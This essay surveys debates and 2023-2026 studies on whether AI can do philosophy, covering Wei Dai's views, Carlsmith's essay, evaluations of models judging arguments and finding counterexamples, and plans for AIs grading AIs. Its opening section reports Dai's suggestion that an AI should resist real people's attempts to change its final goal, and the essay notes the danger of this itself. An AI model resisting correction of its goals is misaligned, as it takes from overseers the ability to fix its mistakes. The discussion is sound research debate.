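Dai suggested a hybrid that would use imitation without depending on it forever. The AI's final goal would refer to what a group of idealised humans would conclude after long reflection. These humans would be emulations living together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment where no outside power could manipulate them. Working out their conclusions would take too much computing power at first, so the builders would give the AI a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from real people, for example by imitating them.

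If something later corrupted the real people's values, the AI might still become powerful enough to work out what the idealised humans would want without relying on the real people. It could then help undo the damage. A pure imitator would copy the corrupted values because it has no other standard to refer to.

Dai said that the AI should protect itself from real people early on, because they might become corrupt in ways it can't yet detect. In particular, it should resist their attempts to change its final goal. But the builders might have described the idealised humans badly. If real people noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, the AI could take this as evidence that they had become corrupt.

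Another commenter warned that "idealised" can be misleading, because these humans might be inaccurate predictions of real people and would be safer only because of the environment they lived in. Outside it, they would have all the usual human weaknesses, plus any errors in the prediction. The commenter still thought they could be useful if they were good enough to build more accurate models of people, which could then replace them.

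Shah said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people thinking about it from far away. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Dai answered that the idealised humans could also choose to have such experiences, once they had found a safe way. Unlike real people, they wouldn't have to face anything strange before they were ready. Shah then withdrew the objection.

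Shah still preferred to deal with human weaknesses by training the people who supervise AI. Dai asked whether having so much power would corrupt them, and doubted that training could reliably prevent it. Shah agreed that this might be a problem, but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out.

In a separate discussion, Shah argued that the main problem was social. He thought it would be extremely hard to build an AI that helps the people in charge of it with metaphilosophy if they don't care about it. If they do care, an AI that defers to them and tries to help should be enough, because people with plenty of time and no material worries could probably make progress. Dai replied that such an AI can't safely ask people about everything it might do. He compared a human to a badly designed AI that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. The AI would have to break its questions into pieces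 that people could handle, and doing this badly might mislead them or even damage their values. Shah suggested expanding what AIs do only gradually, and having cautious people deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large impact.

This depends on many people agreeing to be cautious, and Dai thought such coordination would most likely fail. He asked why Shah, if he expected it to succeed, didn't also expect people to coordinate on delaying AI until they knew how to give it the right motives. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, but people could still agree on rules for later steps, such as settling space, before anyone was ready to take them.

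## 2023 to 2026: Language models that learned philosophy from human text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, including a great deal of philosophy. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes every current model as containing a facsimile of the philosophical literature of all schools and ages, down to informal commentary. Developers then train the model further, using human ratings and tasks whose answers a computer can check. Nobody specifies how philosophical reasoning works at any stage, yet the model can argue that insects feel pain, object to its own argument and answer the objection. This makes it a black-box design in Dai's sense, although companies mostly build such models for other work.

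In 2013, Dai complained that a black-box AI would need superhuman power before it could do any philosophy. That complaint mostly doesn't apply to language models. Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students, so people can examine an AI's philosophy while it is still no better than their own. But the concern about timing would apply again if models became superhuman at everything else while their philosophy stayed at its current level.

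The objections raised in 2019 mostly still apply. Text leaves out much of what changes a philosopher's mind, and builders have no independent standard for judging the results. Researchers can only test how closely models resemble human philosophers, or how often they agree with them.

### Imitating Daniel Dennett

In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported an early test of this kind. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, extra training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each without picking the best. People then had to find Dennett's answer among the five.

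Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. Another 98 people with no special background did little better than chance at telling the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

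This test measures how much a short answer sounds like Dennett. A model could do well by repeating positions Dennett already held, and a brilliant answer that he would never have given would count against it. The test also can't show whether the model would revise its answers for the reasons that would have changed Dennett's mind, which matters more if anyone plans to rely on the model in his place.

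### Judging arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to philosophical skill. They studied questions that have no accessible right answer or accepted method, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments. Since they couldn't grade a model's conclusions, they graded how it judged arguments, reasoning that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on whether a particular objection to it is relevant or misses the point.

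They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target. The models then scored the same critiques. A model's loss is roughly the average distance between its scores and the experts', so lower is better.

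GPT-5, the best model tested, had a loss of 0.208 against Emery Cooper's first ratings. Caspar Oesterheld, rating the same 209 critiques, had a loss of 0.139. Two other human raters also matched Cooper's ratings more closely than GPT-5 did. The team concluded that the best models were approaching expert performance. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do as well as the human raters.

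One of the mistakes they describe involves an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is wrong because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the "ought" comes in with the claim that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision, in an explanation that sounds quite competent.

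Letting models reason at length before answering hardly helped. On a separate measure of how well they ranked critiques, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The team's best guess is that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

The human ratings also have limits. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a model with no loss would reproduce one person's judgement. Models may also score better by recognising style, since the team's long critiques were almost always strong. But when several raters spent seven or eight hours discussing a sample of 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained. This supports the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, at least among people with similar interests. Other researchers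 have begun to use the ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses them to check whether training a model to be cautious about risk also changes how it judges arguments.

### Finding counterexamples

To do philosophy, a model has to come up with arguments as well as judge them. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested this with a method that goes back to Plato. One person defines a concept, another describes a case the definition gets wrong, and they revise the definition to fit. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend and game. One copy of a model then looked for a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

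Some of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples were good. All the judges accepted its counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, which was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. But across a sample of 60, the five human judges accepted only 32 per cent on average, while another copy of the same model accepted 60 per cent. One counterexample relied on children's make-believe being a game without fixed rules. Four of the five humans said that it wasn't a game, but the model judge classed it as one, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. The humans often disagreed with each other, so their verdicts are not a firm standard. But if the model judge was wrong where it differed from them, it was mostly too lenient. In 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a human, it had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected.

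In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, hardly improved after the second round. By Claude's count, the share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48 per cent to 9 per cent. Some decline is natural because a good definition leaves fewer faults to find, but the models kept adding clauses to fix problems that mostly didn't exist. Human philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but Drucker and Mahowald point out that their study didn't test how people would do over a short one.

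### Why philosophy may fall behind

Because a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, developers can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward only the proofs that pass. No program can check an argument about insect pain this way, so developers have to ask people, who are slow and expensive and often disagree.

In a June 2023 discussion with Dai, a commenter expected AI to strengthen the processes that let science correct itself, such as cross-examination and forecasting, and to extend them to philosophy. Dai answered that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The commenter suggested that science and philosophy both depend on intelligence and careful thinking. Dai, who has worked in applied cryptography,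 said that people in that field have plenty of both, but most are not particularly good at philosophy. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that general intelligence is enough for philosophy.

The title of Dai's January 2024 post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, refers to the image generators of the time, which drew convincing people with the wrong number of fingers. Philosophical mistakes may be harder to fix. Anyone can count fingers, but people might not notice when an AI makes a philosophical mistake that most of them also make.

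Another commenter doubted that philosophy deserved special attention, arguing that people wouldn't give power to AIs that were bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ AI mathematicians who were bad at mathematics. If people couldn't tell that the AIs were bad at philosophy, the commenter added, they would have the same problem with economic policies that look good but aren't. Dai replied that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He worried about mistakes that might be permanent, such as people using new technology to lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. Forethought's June 2026 interview with Dai also covered whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

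### Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy

In January 2026, Joe Carlsmith set out a more hopeful view in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, which develops Claude, but he was writing only for himself. Like Dai, he connects philosophy with distributional shift, since people use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. He wants AI to extend concepts in a "human-like" way because there may be no uniquely correct way to do it. For example, whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments could depend on how people happen to extend their moral ideas. People might still want an AI to extend those ideas as they would.

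Carlsmith separates an AI's capability to do philosophy in ways humans would endorse on reflection from its disposition to actually do it that way. He expects capability to arrive by default, because a superintelligent AI will understand human reasoning better than humans do. Such an AI might know what people would conclude about pigs but not act on that conclusion. He therefore regards disposition as the main problem, though he accepts that getting capability early may take deliberate work.

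He also thinks people can build advanced AI without first solving philosophy or settling how to solve it, as long as they take the next few steps well. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone, and it can often ask when it is unsure. People could then use safe AIs to help with the harder questions.

His main exception is manipulation. An AI that can predict how someone will react to any choice of words has to decide which choices are fair. It may not have time to ask the person, or the situation may be too complicated to explain. Asking may itself be manipulation if the AI knows that one wording will get a yes and another a no. People also can't postpone this problem, because they will be relying on such AIs while they work on other problems.

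Carlsmith would start training with examples of philosophy by the best humans. He especially wants examples of people applying a principle to a new case as it comes up, which are rare in academic papers. Court judgements seem a natural source, since judges with different views of what law is can decide differently on the same statutes. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests separately whether a model understands such a view and whether it can apply it. Carlsmith would also have the best human evaluators rate AI reasoning, use other AIs to extend those ratings beyond what people could manage alone, and study what AIs conclude when they reflect on their own views in a contained setting.

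### Whose philosophy to copy

Dai replied that the essay didn't emphasise the difficulties enough, and listed five:

1. Human examples and ratings are slow and expensive, and nothing more basic confirms that they are right. If AIs surpass people in most areas while their philosophy lags, it may be too late to stop.
2. Human ratings are not safe when a superhuman AI is optimising for them.
3. Methods that use AI to help people supervise AI have been underwhelming so far, and philosophy seems to pose special problems for them.
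4. An AI may look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.
5. Much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much.

Dai and Carlsmith are partly talking about different periods when they discuss capability. Carlsmith's argument is about superintelligence, while Dai is worried about the AIs that come before it. The rating of Aunt Dahlia's critic is an example of Dai's concern, since the model's answer reads like good philosophy but isn't. It is little evidence of what a far more capable AI would do. So they disagree about whether people will still be able to correct such faults once AIs are doing most of the important work. Dai later thought that people might be able to if the AIs realised that they are bad at philosophy and saw why that is a reason to pause. He expects AIs to lack this insight by default, but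 thinks it may be easier to give them than philosophical competence.

The fifth point raises a problem that better training wouldn't solve. Dai says builders seem to have two options, or some compromise between them. They can train AI in their own philosophical tradition, which would impose it on everyone else without consent, or they can have it reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, including the mistaken ones. He finds none of these acceptable. An AI that learned from Jain teachers would probably start from the view that people should avoid harming any insect, while one that learned from Descartes, who regarded animals as machines, would start from a very different view of animals.

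Builders may also make this choice without noticing. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic disciplines, describes Project Gutenberg, an online library of older books, as an important source of training text. The philosophers it mentions there are Plato, Aristotle, Descartes and Hume. A model trained on some text from every tradition may still reason by default like the traditions most common in its training text.

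Carlsmith had anticipated part of this, comparing "whose philosophy?" to the question of whose values an AI should serve. He takes no position on either, beyond assuming that the answer is some human or group of humans. But philosophers disagree about method even within one tradition. Carlsmith describes their typical method, reflective equilibrium, as adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together. One commenter suspected that building this method into AI would be a mistake, and cited several philosophers who criticise it. If these critics are right, an AI trained on examples from the best philosophers would learn a flawed method along with their skill.

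### If philosophy is like other sciences

Timothy Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, sees philosophy as much less unusual than Dai does. He considers it a science, though not a natural one, that differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks it makes progress through small contributions from thousands of researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, argues that if he is right, an AI that could carry out the methods of other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and many copies could work on small problems at once. Its author leaned towards Williamson in an earlier version, but now thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

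Dai replied that people have formalised mathematics and science to some extent. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. These formalisms are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Dai thinks people understand mathematics and science better than philosophy, and that this is why they have made faster progress in both and have been able to make AI better at them. He asks why, if philosophy is just another science, our understanding of it lags so far behind.

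The question is fair, but scientists made plenty of progress before anyone had heard of Solomonoff induction, so an AI might also learn philosophy without a formal account of it. A commenter on the earlier version made what seems a stronger point, that an AI's plans will fail if it decides that 2 + 2 = 5, but it may never run into anything that corrects a false moral conclusion. This difference exists whether or not philosophy counts as a science.

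### Letting AIs judge AIs

Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, considered ways round this in July 2026. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could, even in principle, create AIs that get the important moral questions right. One of his reasons is that humans became able to do some philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction, so developers who aim directly for philosophical competence should be able to do at least as well. A sceptic might not accept the argument's assumption that humans have some philosophical knowledge, such as that average utilitarianism is false.

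One of his plans is a ladder of evaluators. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, as many readers of Parfit do, and the plan relies on this.

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to produce AIs that are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

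He admits that the ability to recognise better philosophy might have a limit. Philosophical skill also may not lead to truth, and an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and never agree.

The counterexample experiment suggests that problems could start early. If Claude Opus 4.5 graded its successor, it would reward many counterexamples that people reject, and the successor would learn to produce more of them. A better model might be stricter, but somebody would have to check whether it was. Human graders could also make mistakes. In an interview with Forethought, Adelstein discussed how people might select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and lock in something mediocre. Graders who find concern for insects absurd might mark down a good argument for it, even while trying to judge only the reasoning.

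Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI and the long-run future, has a plan that depends less on human graders. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. The developers would see which did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those AIs the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan.

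He also sees that it could fail, because the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about the others, and getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. If two AIs made the same forecasts but only one thought a beetle's pain mattered, no forecasting contest could show which was right. Cooper and colleagues found that extra reasoning barely helped models judge arguments, which is also a little discouraging if the cause is that the models learned to reason on mathematics and code. But the models they tested were far less capable than the ones Shulman has in mind, and nobody had chosen those models' ways of reasoning by comparing them with alternatives.

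Bentham's Bulldog would combine several such methods and trust the answers on which they converge. He expects AIs to come closer to the right answers than humans would, even if they never find them. If AI became only somewhat better than the best human philosophers, with no new ability to settle the questions that divide them, he thinks it would make sensible decisions, but most of the future's potential value would probably still be lost.
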